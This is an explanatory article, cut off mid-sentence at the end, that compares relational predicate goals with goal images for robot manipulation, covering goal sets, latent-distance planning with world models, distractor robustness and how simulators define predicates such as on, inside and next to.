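# Robot goals stated as relations among objects, compared with goal images

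## What is a relational goal, and how does it differ from a goal image?

In robotics, a goal specification describes the outcome a robot should bring about. Two common kinds for robots that move objects are the goal image, which is a picture of the desired final scene, and the relational goal, which is a set of relations among named objects that must hold at the end, whatever else is true of the scene. For example, someone who wants breakfast laid can show the robot a photograph of a laid table or write that the cup must be on the plate, and each of these leaves different details of the outcome unspecified.

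For example, a cup, a plate, a spoon and a glass start apart on a table, and the task is "cup on plate".

### States, predicates and scene graphs

The state is the full physical situation on that table. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a standard task for comparing household robots, wrote the state as a product of poses, S = S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ, with one pose (a position and an orientation in three dimensions) for each rigid part in the scene. Four movable objects with six degrees of freedom each require 24 numbers. The state leaves out velocities, masses and friction because it only specifies where the task begins and where it should end.

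An observation is what the sensors record of a state, usually a camera image. A robot in a real kitchen has only observations, whereas the designer of a simulated experiment can normally read the state too. Closing the curtains changes only the observation, while sliding the glass 3 cm to the left also changes the state. If the user wanted the cup on the plate, both changes are nuisance detail, which is anything that changes the image but not whether the user would call the task done.

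A predicate is a yes-or-no function of the state of one or more objects, such as on(cup, plate). In *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025) use the term "ground atom" for a predicate with its objects filled in, and describe a state as the set of ground atoms that are true in it. For the table at the start, that set is {on(cup, table), on(plate, table), on(spoon, table), on(glass, table)}. This description leaves out nearly all of the 24 numbers, so it is the same for every arrangement in which the four objects rest apart on the table.

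A predicate checker is a program or network that decides from sensor data whether a predicate holds. Before anyone can build one, somebody has to decide what the predicate means. In *Embodied Active Learning of Relational State Abstractions for Bilevel Planning* (2023), a ground atom holds if a human expert would say that it does, and the robot has to ask because it starts without the expert's rule. Even a plain word like "on" is hard to define. Batra and colleagues point out that a cup on a table and a clock on the wall have quite different geometric relations to what supports them.

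A scene graph arranges the same facts as a network, with objects as nodes and the relations between them as labelled edges. *Visual Relationship Detection using Scene Graphs* (2020) defines it as a pair (O, E), where O is a set of objects, each with a class and attributes, and every edge in E is a triple such as (cup, on, plate). Scene graphs come from computer vision, and *Scene Graph Parsing as Dependency Parsing* (2018) credits them to Johnson and colleagues (2015) and lists image retrieval among their uses. A relational goal specifies a small part of such a graph, here a single edge, and leaves the rest unspecified.

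### One state or many

The goal set is all the world states that count as success under a given goal. For a relational goal with predicates P₁ to Pₖ, it is

S* = {s ∈ S : P₁(s), P₂(s), …, Pₖ(s) are all true}.

Batra and colleagues offer this as one convenient way to specify which final states are acceptable. Ståhlberg and Geffner give an equivalent definition in terms of atoms, in which a state s is a goal state if it contains every atom of the goal G (G ⊆ s). *GoalNet* (2022), a system that infers goals from human demonstrations, defines its goal states as all the states for which a goal-check function returns 1, meaning success.

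A very large set of states satisfies the goal on(cup, plate). The cup can be in the middle of the plate or near the rim, its handle can point in any direction, and the plate can be at either end of the table. The set also includes states in which a glass lies on the floor. Adding another predicate to the goal can only remove states from the set.

Leaving a relation out of the goal does not forbid it. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) distinguishes closed-world planning, which treats facts missing from a state description as false, from open-world planning, which treats them as unknown. This choice affects what an agent believes about the present scene but not the goal condition G ⊆ s, so under either convention the spoon may end up on the plate beside the cup.

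Some instructions need several sets of predicates. In an example from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a language model turns "Put two of the boxes under the rack" into three alternative goals, one for each pair of the three boxes in the scene. The goal set is the union of the three, so achieving any one of them is enough.

A goal image is one observation of one state. It shows the cup at a particular spot on the plate, and the spoon and the glass at particular spots too. If the robot must reproduce that state exactly, the goal set is a single point in 24 dimensions, which no robot will reach. Everyone who works with goal images therefore adds a tolerance, which the image doesn't specify.

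The tolerances in use vary a good deal. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) lists those for five simulated tasks in which the robot receives a goal image. A carried block must come within 4 cm of its place in the goal state. A two-joint arm must match each joint angle to within 0.05 radians. In a task where a disk pushes a T-shaped block, the block's angle may be off by up to 20 degrees. Two of the tasks had no ready-made criterion, so Hara and Suzuki wrote one. When they allowed the robot's hand to be 4 cm from its pictured position, many trials counted as successes before the robot had moved, so they settled on 2 cm, which changed the goal set but not the goal images.

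Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, bring the missing part into the open. Their agent receives a reference state g, which supplies the desired values, and a separate query q, a string of zeros and ones that marks which coordinates count. A state s succeeds if

(1/|q|) Σ qᵢ(sᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε,

where |q| is the number of marked coordinates and ε the tolerance. With ones everywhere, the robot must match the whole scene. With ones only on the coordinates of the cup's position, the spoon and the glass drop out. This is still not the same as on(cup, plate). The target is a fixed point in the room, and if somebody slides the plate aside the goal set stays behind. A relation moves with the plate, because it ties the positions of two objects together.

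There is evidence that complete goals make learning harder. Vélez García and colleagues trained agents by hindsight relabelling, which treats the state an attempt reached as if it had been the goal. Averaged over manipulation tasks and five learning algorithms, success rose from 24.5% with full-state goals to 55.0% with queries. Agents that trained only on the coordinates in the official test reached 60.6%. In a maze task whose state held nothing irrelevant, queries gave no gain (47.2% against 47.5%), as expected if irrelevant coordinates were the cause. Ståhlberg and Geffner also used hindsight relabelling, with sets of atoms as goals, and found goals built from parts of the original goal particularly effective on large planning problems. Both results favour partial goals over complete ones. However, the experiments compared only coordinate goals with each other and atom goals with each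 other, so they do not directly support the claim that relations work better than goal images.

### Five formats

Batra and colleagues sort goals by the form in which the agent receives them.

| Format | What the agent receives | The cup and the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Target coordinates, bounding boxes or full poses | The cup's centre of mass at a stated point |
| Image | A picture of the goal state | A photograph of the cup on the plate |
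| Language | A description in words | "Put the cup on the plate" |
| Experience | Time inside the scene in its goal condition | A look around the table before someone takes the cup off the plate |
| Predicate | A set of predicates that must hold | on(cup, plate) |

Taking a picture is convenient, but images are incomplete too. An object that is out of view or hidden behind another could be in many places that fit the picture. If the glass is hidden behind the cup in the photograph, the robot cannot tell where the glass belongs. Images can also make it hard for a user to specify that one object should be inside another. A photograph of an opaque cup from the side looks the same whether or not it holds a short spoon. A video from well-chosen camera positions would resolve some of these ambiguities.

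A goal image can constrain the visible objects more tightly than the user needs without constraining the hidden ones. The predicate inside(spoon, cup) does not depend on where the camera was, at least when the user writes it down.

With an experience goal, the robot has to "make it like it was before", such as by returning a kitchen to the clean state it once knew. Batra and colleagues suggest that the robot might also spend time in scenes that are not the goal, so that it can learn which attributes matter. It can't make that comparison from a single photograph.

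They have mixed views on predicate goals. Predicates are precise and easy to evaluate but not necessarily a natural interface for people, and they see predicates more as a common layer into which a system could translate the other formats. They still use predicates to measure success. Completion is the percentage of yes-or-no tests on the relevant objects that the final scene passes, and it falls to zero if the agent fails a "do no harm" test, for instance by moving objects unrelated to the task. They prefer separate thresholds to an average distance because sensible tolerances differ. A book may go anywhere on a table, while a flower has to go into a narrow vase.

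A test may involve several objects, such as the pose of a cup relative to its saucer. Batra and colleagues doubt that relational tests are needed as often as one might think. If a cup has to end up a few millimetres above the tabletop and only a few objects are present, putting it on the saucer may be the only way to get it there, and a height threshold would then be enough. This depends heavily on the scene. On the table with the spoon, a cup resting on the spoon would also be a few millimetres up, so it would pass the same height test.

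None of the paper's own five testbeds uses a goal image. Three use geometric goals, one uses predicates and one uses experience. In the house-cleaning testbed, where the robot carries objects between rooms, an object counts as correctly placed if it is within 1 metre of its target, so a cup standing beside the plate would pass.

### Planning with a world model

A world model is a learned model that predicts the results of a sequence of actions, so that an agent can compare plans before it moves. One common way to search for a plan is the cross-entropy method. The agent randomly samples candidate action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, runs each through the model, and scores the predicted outcome against the goal. It then refits the distribution to the best few and samples again. In one experiment in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), each search took 15 rounds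 of 300 candidates, with the best 10 kept each time. When the goal is an image, the score is often a latent distance, the distance between a network's numerical encodings of two images. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes the loop in this form. The robot may then carry out only the first action, look again and replan, as in Mylonas and Spyropoulos's *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026). Or it may carry out the whole plan first, as when Hara and Suzuki ran all 25 planned steps before taking a new image.

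### Format, prediction and test

Such a system involves three separate choices: the format of the user's goal, the quantity the model predicts, and the test for success. People who compare "image-based" and "relational" agents often confuse these choices.

In Hara and Suzuki's experiments, only the goal was an image. The model predicted a latent state, a compact encoding without pixels, and success depended on positions in centimetres. The encoding and the positions need not agree. On a cube-stacking task, a linear readout of the baseline model's encodings recovered the hand position with a median error of 3.2 cm, while the test allowed 2 cm.

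A robot can be given its goal as an image and still plan symbolically. In *STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026), the user supplies pictures of the start and the goal. The system turns both into true-or-false values for predicates it learned from earlier images, and a classical planner searches over those values. The plan has to reach a state that is "task-equivalent" to the pictured one, meaning that the same actions are possible there, with the same outcomes, and the same task goals are met. One picture therefore stands for a set of states. *Points2Plans* (2024) starts from a sentence instead, and the goal it plans for is a set of predicates from a fixed list. Its model predicts latent states and decodes them into predicates.

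The sentence that describes a task can also differ from the predicates that define success. In LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, the robot receives each task as a sentence, and a program judges the result by checking predicates on the simulator's state. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) prints LIBERO's goal files. "Put the bowl on the plate" matches its predicate, On(bowl, plate). But "open the top drawer and put the bowl inside" becomes a single containment predicate, with no separate check on the drawer, and the test for "put both moka pots on the stove" also requires the stove to be on, which the sentence does not mention.

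To credit a result to the goal format, a study has to hold the other two choices and the scoring rule fixed. Mylonas and Spyropoulos kept the same goal images, world model and test, and changed only how the planner scored predictions against the goal image. This raised success in a two-room navigation task from 27 to 49 out of 50. Hara and Suzuki changed only how the model was trained and gained 3.5 percentage points on the block-pushing task. An image-driven agent may therefore perform poorly for reasons that have little to do with the goal image.

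The test can also favour one goal format. If a program judges success by on(cup, plate), an agent given on(cup, plate) as its goal has been given the test itself, while an agent given a photograph must work out which of its features count. For a related reason, Batra and colleagues would keep some of the exact test parameters unpublished. They think the robot should be able to work out the goal from its specification.

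## What does an agent try to match when its goal is an image?

What an agent tries to match depends as much on the rule that scores its predicted scenes against the goal image as on the image itself. For the same photograph of a cup on a plate, one rule may favour plans that put the cup in the right place, while another may favour plans that return the robot's arm to its position in the photograph.

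### Pixel distance

The simplest rule subtracts the two images pixel by pixel, squares the differences and adds them up:

D(x, g) = Σ (xᵢ − gᵢ)²

In a grey image of 128 by 128 pixels, with brightness levels from 0 to 255, a cup might cover 20 by 20 pixels and differ from the table by 50 levels. If the cup is in the wrong place and doesn't overlap its position in the goal image, 400 pixels show table instead of cup and another 400 show cup instead of table. Each adds 50² = 2,500 to the squared distance between the images, for a total of 2,000,000. If the cup is in the right place but the light is brighter, a uniform change of b levels adds 16,384 × b², which reaches 2,000,000 when b is about 11. The image with the cup in the right place is then as far from the goal image as the one with the cup in the wrong place.

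A change in lighting doesn't affect planning if it makes the room equally brighter under every plan. A planner only ranks plans against each other, and the light adds the same 2,000,000 to each plan's distance from the goal image, so the order stays the same. The light does cause errors if the agent uses a fixed threshold to decide whether it has finished, or if the agent's own actions change the light. For instance, if the arm throws a shadow on the table, moving the shadow may lower the distance more than moving the cup.

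Pixel distance also gives more weight to large objects. An out-of-place arm that covers 1,200 pixels at the same contrast adds 6,000,000, three times as much as the cup. Sliding the cup sideways adds 100,000 per pixel for the first 20 pixels, after which the total stays at 2,000,000 however far away the cup is. If the cup starts well clear of its target, small movements in any direction therefore leave the pixel distance unchanged.

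### Latent distance and V-JEPA 2-AC

Most current systems use latent distance, which is the distance between the encodings that a network, the encoder, gives to the current image and the goal image. Designers hope that training makes this distance large for differences that matter and small for the rest.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained the encoder in *V-JEPA 2* by hiding parts of videos and having a second network predict the encodings of the hidden parts, rather than their pixels. Encoding unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, doesn't improve these predictions, so the encoder can leave them out. The same reasoning doesn't apply to wallpaper, which is among the easiest things in a video to predict because it looks the same in every frame. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, call such properties "slow features" and argue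 that this kind of training rewards a network for encoding them, even when they have no bearing on the task.

V-JEPA 2-AC, the version that controls a robot, works in these steps:

1. The encoder, which learned from over a million hours of internet video and then stays fixed, turns each camera frame into a grid of 16 by 16 cells with 1,408 numbers per cell, about 360,000 numbers in all.
2. A predictor with 300 million parameters takes the encoded frame, the state of the robot's hand (position, orientation and gripper opening) and an action, and outputs an encoding of the next frame. It learned this from less than 62 hours of robot video, without labels for the task or for success.
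3. To plan, the system encodes the current frame and the goal image. It samples action sequences with the cross-entropy method and predicts the encoding at the end of each.
4. It scores each sequence by ‖ẑ − z_g‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted encoding ẑ and the goal's encoding z_g.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, takes a new frame and plans again.

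Step 4 sums over every cell of the grid, including those that show the arm and the edge of the table, and does not treat the cells that show the cup differently.

In three reaching tasks, the robot only had to move its hand to the place shown, and the hand ended within 4 cm of its target. Picking an object up and putting it down elsewhere took three goal images. The first showed the gripper holding the object, the second showed the object near its destination, and the third showed it in place. The planner worked towards the first for 4 time steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. The robot was tested in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, with ten trials per object in each. It succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 65% with a box.

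Assran and colleagues also tested two competing systems on goal images. Octo, a network that imitates recorded robot movements, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. Cosmos, a video generator that they turned into a world model, succeeded with neither object in one laboratory and took 4 minutes to compute each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC.

### The arm in the picture

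The first of the three pictures shows the cup in the gripper, so it has to include the arm. Somebody must therefore stage the grasp before the robot can perform it. The picture also specifies how the gripper should hold the cup, which doesn't matter to a user who wants the cup on the plate.

However, including the arm in the goal image helps the planner. The cup doesn't move while the hand approaches it, so only the arm's movement can bring the predicted scene closer to the goal image. A photograph of a laid table with no robot in it wouldn't guide this approach, and the arm would count as a mismatch whenever it was in view.

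*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated task in which a robot had to push an object across a table. The arm had the same pose in the starting scene and in the goal image, so only the object's position differed. No model trained with fewer than about 10²² arithmetic operations succeeded, even though moving the object towards its target was enough to count as success. Plain reaching had needed about a hundredth as many operations.

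### One goal image instead of three

RoboJEPA uses the same method as V-JEPA 2-AC on a larger scale, with up to 8 billion parameters and training data from 12 kinds of robot. Zholus and colleagues gave RoboJEPA a single image of the final state, without the intermediate images. They made that image by running the arm through a fixed motion and placing the object in its grasp by hand. For context, they also ran two systems that take a written instruction. The success rates on a real arm were as follows.

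| System | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | One image | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | One image | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Goal images did better than text instructions on two of the three tasks, but the systems differed in more than their goals. The text systems turn camera images and an instruction directly into actions, without searching through the predictions of a world model. Their final round of training was on DROID, a collection of recordings from this type of robot, whereas RoboJEPA learned from a mixture of 23 datasets that included DROID. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5 scored 0% on lifting the object because words like "lift" are rare in DROID. They describe the text results as contextual references, not directly comparable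 baselines. Neither text system works with a predicate such as on(cup, plate), so the results also don't show how goal images compare with relations.

RoboJEPA's 27% success rate on pick and place is far below V-JEPA 2-AC's 80% and 65%. The scenes and trials differ, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to RoboJEPA's lack of intermediate goal images. But RoboJEPA's predictor is more than 25 times larger and was trained on about a hundred times as much robot data, so the intermediate images probably account for much of V-JEPA 2-AC's advantage.

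### How closely latent distance follows physical distance

LeWorldModel is a small world model that compresses each frame into a latent vector of 192 numbers and plans using the squared distance between these vectors. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies it mainly on Push-T, where a disk pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. Across random pairs of scenes, the rank correlation between latent and physical distance was only 0.13, where 1 would mean that both distances rank the pairs identically. Hu and colleagues had reported this figure earlier and concluded that the physical state barely influences the latent distance.

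Bhosikar and colleagues explain the figure differently. They moved only the block, in images 224 pixels wide. The latent distance reached 59% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes after 16 pixels, and 88% after 32. It can't rise much further, so it ranks pairs that are far apart in nearly random order. The correlation was 0.41 among the closest 5% of pairs and 0.57 among the closest 0.1%. Latent distance therefore plateaus much as pixel distance does, and gives a planner little guidance until the planner is close to the goal.

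At short range, latent distance does depend mostly on the right object, the block. Copying the block's position and angle from one scene into another accounted for 99% of the squared latent distance between the two scenes, compared with 44% for the disk's position (the shares overlap). But a Push-T scene contains hardly anything to encode besides the block and the disk.

The same encoder's output can change greatly when an image changes too little for people to notice. Bhosikar and colleagues altered each pixel of the goal images by at most 4 of the 255 brightness levels, choosing the changes so that the encoding resembled that of a scene with the block 17 pixels away. Success fell from 87.0% to 32.3% over 300 episodes, whereas with random noise twice as strong it was 87.7%. The planner still worked properly, but it was planning for the wrong place. With changes of up to 8 levels, the block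 ended nearer to the false target than to the true one in 65% of episodes. The 4-level change would have had little effect on pixel distance. In the 128 by 128 image it adds at most 262,144, about an eighth of what the misplaced cup adds.

An attacker needs the encoder's weights and access to the goal image to do this, so it is mainly a security problem. An accident in the same study is more worrying for ordinary use. In Reacher, where a two-joint arm moves over a chequered floor, the renderer used for new goal images drew the floor pattern shifted slightly from its position in the training images. Although the arm had not moved, the encoder placed the new image further from the original (223 squared units) than an image in which the arm had turned by 0.4 radians (193). Success with these goal images dropped from 56% to between 27% and 30%.

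### Backgrounds and moving distractors

Toso and colleagues tested how DINO-WM, which plans by latent distance with a pretrained image encoder, handles changes to a whole scene's appearance that leave its physics the same. They used 50 pairs of starts and goals per condition. In PointMaze, a navigation task, the model succeeded in 80% of episodes with the familiar background, 72% after a slight colour change and 48% with a strong colour gradient. Moving dots made almost no difference. On Push-T, where the model had only 1,000 training samples, success fell from 48% with the familiar background to 38% after a slight colour change, 14% after a large one and 12% with moving distractors. Differences of a few points mean little with 50 episodes, but most of these drops are far larger.

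A little algebra shows how a background can upset a ranking of plans. Suppose it shifts every predicted encoding by the same amount n. The squared distance becomes

‖ẑ + n − z_g‖² = ‖ẑ − z_g‖² + 2n·(ẑ − z_g) + ‖n‖².

The last term is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect which plan is chosen. The middle term varies from plan to plan unless n is perpendicular to the directions in which the plans differ. It was zero in the brightness example because the cup's old and new places cancelled out, but this isn't guaranteed in a learned encoding. The predictor may also make worse predictions in scenes unlike its training data, and success rates alone can't separate the two effects.

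Distractors that look like the target object are even harder to ignore. In *World Models with Configurable Perception*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) pasted up to eight moving, recoloured copies of the target into the images of three simulated tasks: navigation between two rooms, Push-T and moving a cube with a robot arm. In the cube task, each copy showed a whole arm with its cube. The copies followed realistic paths but touched nothing. With eight copies, existing world models kept on average only 42.0% of the success they had without any, even though they had also trained with eight. More varied training data, the usual remedy for distraction, did not work reliably here. That makes sense, since a copy moves just as the target does, so a model can't tell from its motion that it is irrelevant.

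In *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much other moving objects affect a world model's image encodings. In MiniGrid, a simple grid world, they varied a ball's path while keeping the agent's path fixed. The ball produced 0.38 times as much variation in LeWorldModel's encodings as the agent's movement. In two driving simulators, with other traffic in place of the ball, the ratios were 0.49 and 0.09. The latent distance to the goal can therefore change when the ball rolls, even if the agent stands still.

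### Keeping the image but filtering it

All of these groups kept the goal image and changed what the agent extracts from it.

Toso and colleagues merge states that behave alike. If two scenes differ only in their wallpaper, the same things will happen in both, so their encodings should coincide. The formal tool is a bisimulation metric, which measures how differently two states evolve:

d(z, z′) = |r(z) − r(z′)| + γ W₁(P(·|z), P(·|z′)).

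Here r is the reward in a state, P(·|z) is the distribution of states that follow z, W₁ measures how far apart two distributions are, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The method drops the reward term, because its world model trains without rewards, and adds a small network trained to make the distance between two encodings equal the remaining term. The network could satisfy this by giving every scene the same encoding, so a further penalty pushes the encodings to spread out. This penalty does not apply to the main direction of variation in the original encodings, because in the maze images that direction mostly reflects the background.

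With this filter, PointMaze success hardly depended on the background. On Push-T, the filtered planner succeeded less often than DINO-WM in the familiar scene (36% versus 48%) but more often on average under changed conditions (about 33% versus 25%). The changes therefore reduced its success rate by 7.8% in relative terms, compared with 47.6% for DINO-WM.

Merging states by their dynamics removes wallpaper, but it doesn't account for what the user wants. A spoon beside the plate moves when the arm pushes it, so the encoding keeps its position even if the user doesn't care where the spoon goes. A red cup and a blue cup behave identically, so dynamics alone give no reason to keep the distinction between them, which the reward term would have preserved for a user who wants the red one on the plate.

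ConfigWM, Shen and colleagues' system, gets the missing information from the user through a short text query that names the relevant object. They trained its encoder on pairs of images, one with distractors and one without, to produce the clean image's encoding from the cluttered image and the query. During planning, ConfigWM filters both the current frame and the goal image through the same query. With eight distractors, it kept 83.8% of its success rate without distractors, compared with 42.0% for the other models. Planning depends on the query. When Shen and colleagues changed the query to name a different object in the scene, average success under distraction fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% achieved with random actions.

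The comparison slightly favours ConfigWM, because the other models received no query and so had less information about which object mattered. ConfigWM's encoder had also been trained on distractors of the same kind. The goal is no longer purely an image, because the picture shows where the object should go and a sentence specifies which object to move.

Shi and colleagues go furthest in their version of the cube task. Their system reads the cube's state from the images and scores plans with an object-centred cost function, so the arm and the background don't affect the score. The goal image then serves to specify coordinates, much like a query in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* that marks only the cup's position. Both have the same weakness, because the target position stays fixed even if someone moves the plate. To get a relation from the image, a system has to read predicates from it, as STRIPS-WM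 does.

This system solved 91.7% of cube episodes, compared with published scores of 74% for LeWorldModel and 86% for DINO-WM. The object-centred cost may explain little of this improvement. On a separate set of episodes, the planner with this cost succeeded only 74% of the time, which rose to 91% when Shi and colleagues gave its search a better starting point. The benchmark is also easier than it looks, because when Bhosikar and colleagues ran LeWorldModel on the cube task, the cube was already within the 4 cm tolerance at the start of 73.2% of their episodes. Both groups took goal images from 25 steps after the start, so many of Shi and colleagues' episodes may also have begun with the cube in place.

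### Goals that are too far away

An agent may encode the right object from a goal image and still fail because it starts too far from the goal to work out how to move the object there. Experiments can distinguish this failure from one caused by nuisance detail, such as a changed background. If the agent succeeds again once the old background is restored, with the same start and goal, nuisance detail caused the failure. If it succeeds when it starts closer to the goal in an unchanged scene, the distance caused the failure.

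Assran and colleagues give two reasons why distant goals are hard. A world model bases each new prediction on its previous ones, so its errors accumulate, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. Even with ten choices per step, the 18 steps of their pick-and-place task would allow 10¹⁸ sequences. Some tasks pose a further difficulty because the robot must make its view less like the goal image before it can match it.

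Zholus and colleagues built such a task by putting a kitchen appliance between the robot's hand and its target. Models trained on two-step predictions did badly, and one with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. The researchers then repeated the last phase of training with ten-step predictions and higher-resolution images. Performance then rose steadily with the amount of training, although models below 300 million parameters still left the hand stuck on the wrong side of the appliance. Because the image resolution also changed, the longer predictions may not explain the whole improvement. The agent planned towards a goal image both times, so the goal format doesn't explain any of the improvement.

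MiniGrid has both problems, a rolling ball and walls to get around. Shi and colleagues compared planners there that used the same LeWorldModel encodings. A planner that searched by latent distance succeeded in 13.6% of episodes. One that read the agent's position, the goal and the walls out of the encodings, then computed a shortest path, succeeded in 78.8%. Separating the ball's motion from the agent's raised this to 82.4%. The planners also differed in the supervision and computing they received, so the first gap may not come entirely from how they used the encodings. Still, the results suggest that the ball was the smaller problem, and that the encodings held most of the necessary information but the distance between them was a poor guide through the walls. In the two driving simulators, where the goal image came from only 25 steps ahead, latent distance did nearly as well as the explicit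 planner (90% against 99%, and 92% against 98%).

Stating the goal as a relation instead of an image may not solve these problems. A yes-or-no test of on(cup, plate) gives the same answer for every scene in which the cup is not yet on the plate, so it stays flat over an even wider range of scenes than latent distance does. An agent with a relational goal also needs intermediate goals, such as holding(cup), though nobody would have to stage a photograph of the grasp.

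## How does a machine decide that a cup is on a plate?

A robot with the goal on(cup, plate) needs a predicate checker to detect when the goal is met so that it can stop. A programmer can build one by writing a geometric rule, by training a classifier on labelled scenes, or by passing a camera image to a vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text) and asking whether the cup is on the plate. These methods make different mistakes, and they can disagree even when none of them is wrong, because each uses its own meaning of "on".

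### A geometric rule

A simple rule for on(a, b) might require all of the following:

- Contact: the gap between the surfaces of a and b is at most 2 mm.
- Height: the lowest point of a is within 1 cm of the highest point of b.
- Overlap: seen from above, at least half of a's outline lies inside b's.

The contact test rejects a cup that the robot is holding above the plate. The height test rejects a cup that stands on the table and touches the plate's edge, and the overlap test rejects a cup that hangs mostly over the rim.

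The thresholds are hard to choose. Suppose the plate's rim is 2 cm above the table and its flat centre only 0.5 cm. The base of a properly placed cup is then 1.5 cm below the plate's highest point, so the cup fails the height test. Raising the height threshold to 2 cm fixes this, but a cup standing on the table then passes the height test too, and only the overlap test can reject it. A cup lying on its side in the middle of the plate may pass all the tests, and so may a cup that the robot has lowered onto the plate but not released.

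Some developers are much stricter about overlap. In Isaac Lab Arena's *Object Placement*, a guide to arranging objects in simulated scenes, the upper object's whole footprint must lie within the lower object's extents. This rule is sensible for placing a cup safely at the start of an experiment, but it would be an odd test of success, because a tray wider than a stool could never count as "on" it.

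### How BEHAVIOR checks its predicates

BEHAVIOR is a benchmark of simulated household activities, such as setting a table, with predicates as goals. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), which describes the version with 1,000 activities, adapts its predicates from *iGibson 2.0* (2021), an earlier household simulator. The checker reads exact positions and contacts from the simulator, so it makes no perceptual errors. Its main spatial definitions are:

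| Predicate | Holds if |
|---|---|
| OnTopOf(a, b) | A vertical line from a's centre of mass hits b below it but not above it, and a and b touch |
| InsideOf(a, b) | Two lines at right angles through a's centre of mass each hit b in both directions |
| NextTo(a, b) | A horizontal line from a's centre of mass hits b, and the gap between their closest points is below a threshold proportional to their average size |

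OnTopOf has no height or overlap threshold, so the plate's rim causes no trouble. The condition about the line above keeps a cup on a cupboard's inner shelf from counting as on top of the cupboard. If the cup stands on a saucer and the saucer on the plate, OnTopOf is false for the cup and plate because they don't touch, though many people laying a table would say the cup is on the plate. OnTopOf is also false for a pan on a ring-shaped trivet, because the line down from the pan's centre passes through the hole.

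InsideOf also gives odd results. A spoon lying in a soup plate, below the rim, counts as inside the plate as well as on top of it, because the plate's sides surround it. A ball on the floor under the exact centre of a square table counts as inside the table, because the table's two diagonals are at right angles and end in its legs.

BEHAVIOR's developers have since changed this test. The current code, as documented in BEHAVIOR's *Inside*, counts an object as inside a container if the centre of its bounding box (the smallest upright box around it) is in a region marked as the container's fillable volume. This fixes the problem with the table, which has no such region, but an object can still count as inside while sticking out. An 18 cm spoon leaning in a 10 cm glass counts as inside because its centre is below the rim, but a 25 cm spoon does not. A note in the code suggests checking points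 on the object's surface instead.

The same code can also place an object inside a container to set up a task. It rejects a placement if the object cuts into a wall, touches nothing within half a second, or pushes the container out of position. The success test doesn't check any of this, so an arrangement that the code would reject as a starting scene can still count as success.

Other definitions depend on a single number. A microwave door counts as open once its hinge has moved more than 5% of its range, which is 4.5 degrees for a door that swings through 90. In *Mini-BEHAVIOR* (2023), a simplified, grid-based version of BEHAVIOR, NextTo means two objects are in adjacent cells. A robot's success rate on "next to" in one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of its rate in the other.

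### Near, left of and on

"Near" depends on scale. If BEHAVIOR's threshold were half the objects' average size, two 8 cm cups would have to be within 4 cm of each other, and two 2-metre sofas within 1 metre. The simulator Habitat instead uses a fixed default of 0.3 for its "next to" function, according to AI Habitat's *habitat.sims.habitat simulator.sim utilities*. If distances are in metres, cups 25 cm apart count as next to each other, but sofas 40 cm apart do not.

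The order of the objects can also matter, even though people treat "next to" as symmetric. Under the written definition in *BEHAVIOR-1K*, a horizontal line from the plate's centre of mass can hit a cup standing beside it, so NextTo(plate, cup) is true. A horizontal line from the cup's centre of mass, about 4 cm up, passes over the plate, so NextTo(cup, plate) is false.

The answer also depends on how the test is implemented. BEHAVIOR's *Adjacency* describes the current test for whether one object is beside another, which checks along 16 horizontal directions from the centre of the bounding box. If these directions are evenly spaced, they are 22.5 degrees apart, and a narrow object can stand between two of them. The test would then miss a glass 7 cm wide standing 3.5 cm from the rim of a plate 26 cm across, if the glass were midway between two directions.

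"Left of" depends on a viewpoint, and a goal such as left_of(fork, plate) doesn't specify one. *Efficient State Abstraction using Object-centered Predicates for Manipulation Planning* (Agostini and Lee, 2020) compares descriptions from an observer's viewpoint with descriptions from the objects' own. In the object-centered descriptions, every object has six named sides that turn with it, so two aligned blocks keep the same pair of predicates when they are turned together. Descriptions from the observer's viewpoint have to switch predicates as the blocks turn, and they have no predicates for the angles in between.

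This works for objects that have a front, but a round plate has none, so its left side would depend on how someone happened to draw its bounding box. When people lay a table, "left" means the diner's left. A robot working across the table from the diner and using its camera as the reference would put every fork on the wrong side, and its checker would mark the task as complete.

Even "on" changes meaning when it is defined in an object's own frame. Agostini and Lee use it to refer to the object's top side, whichever way that side faces. If a plate stands on its edge in a rack, its top faces sideways, and a second plate leaning against that face is "on" it. They therefore use a separate predicate to track which sides can support weight. They also write the arguments in the opposite order, so "on plate cup" means the cup is on the plate. If a goal is copied between systems that order the arguments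 differently, it can still be well formed but specify that the plate should be on the cup.

### A classifier trained on labelled scenes

A programmer can collect scenes in which the relation holds and scenes in which it doesn't, and train a network to tell them apart, instead of writing a rule. One influential reason to do this is that someone who can't program could then teach a robot a new relation by arranging a few objects. Förster, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *On Learning Scene-aware Generative State Abstractions for Task-level Mobile Manipulation Planning*, pursued this aim for two relations, "inside" and a version of "on" for cluttered surfaces.

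Their classifier C takes a scene x and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training reduces the loss

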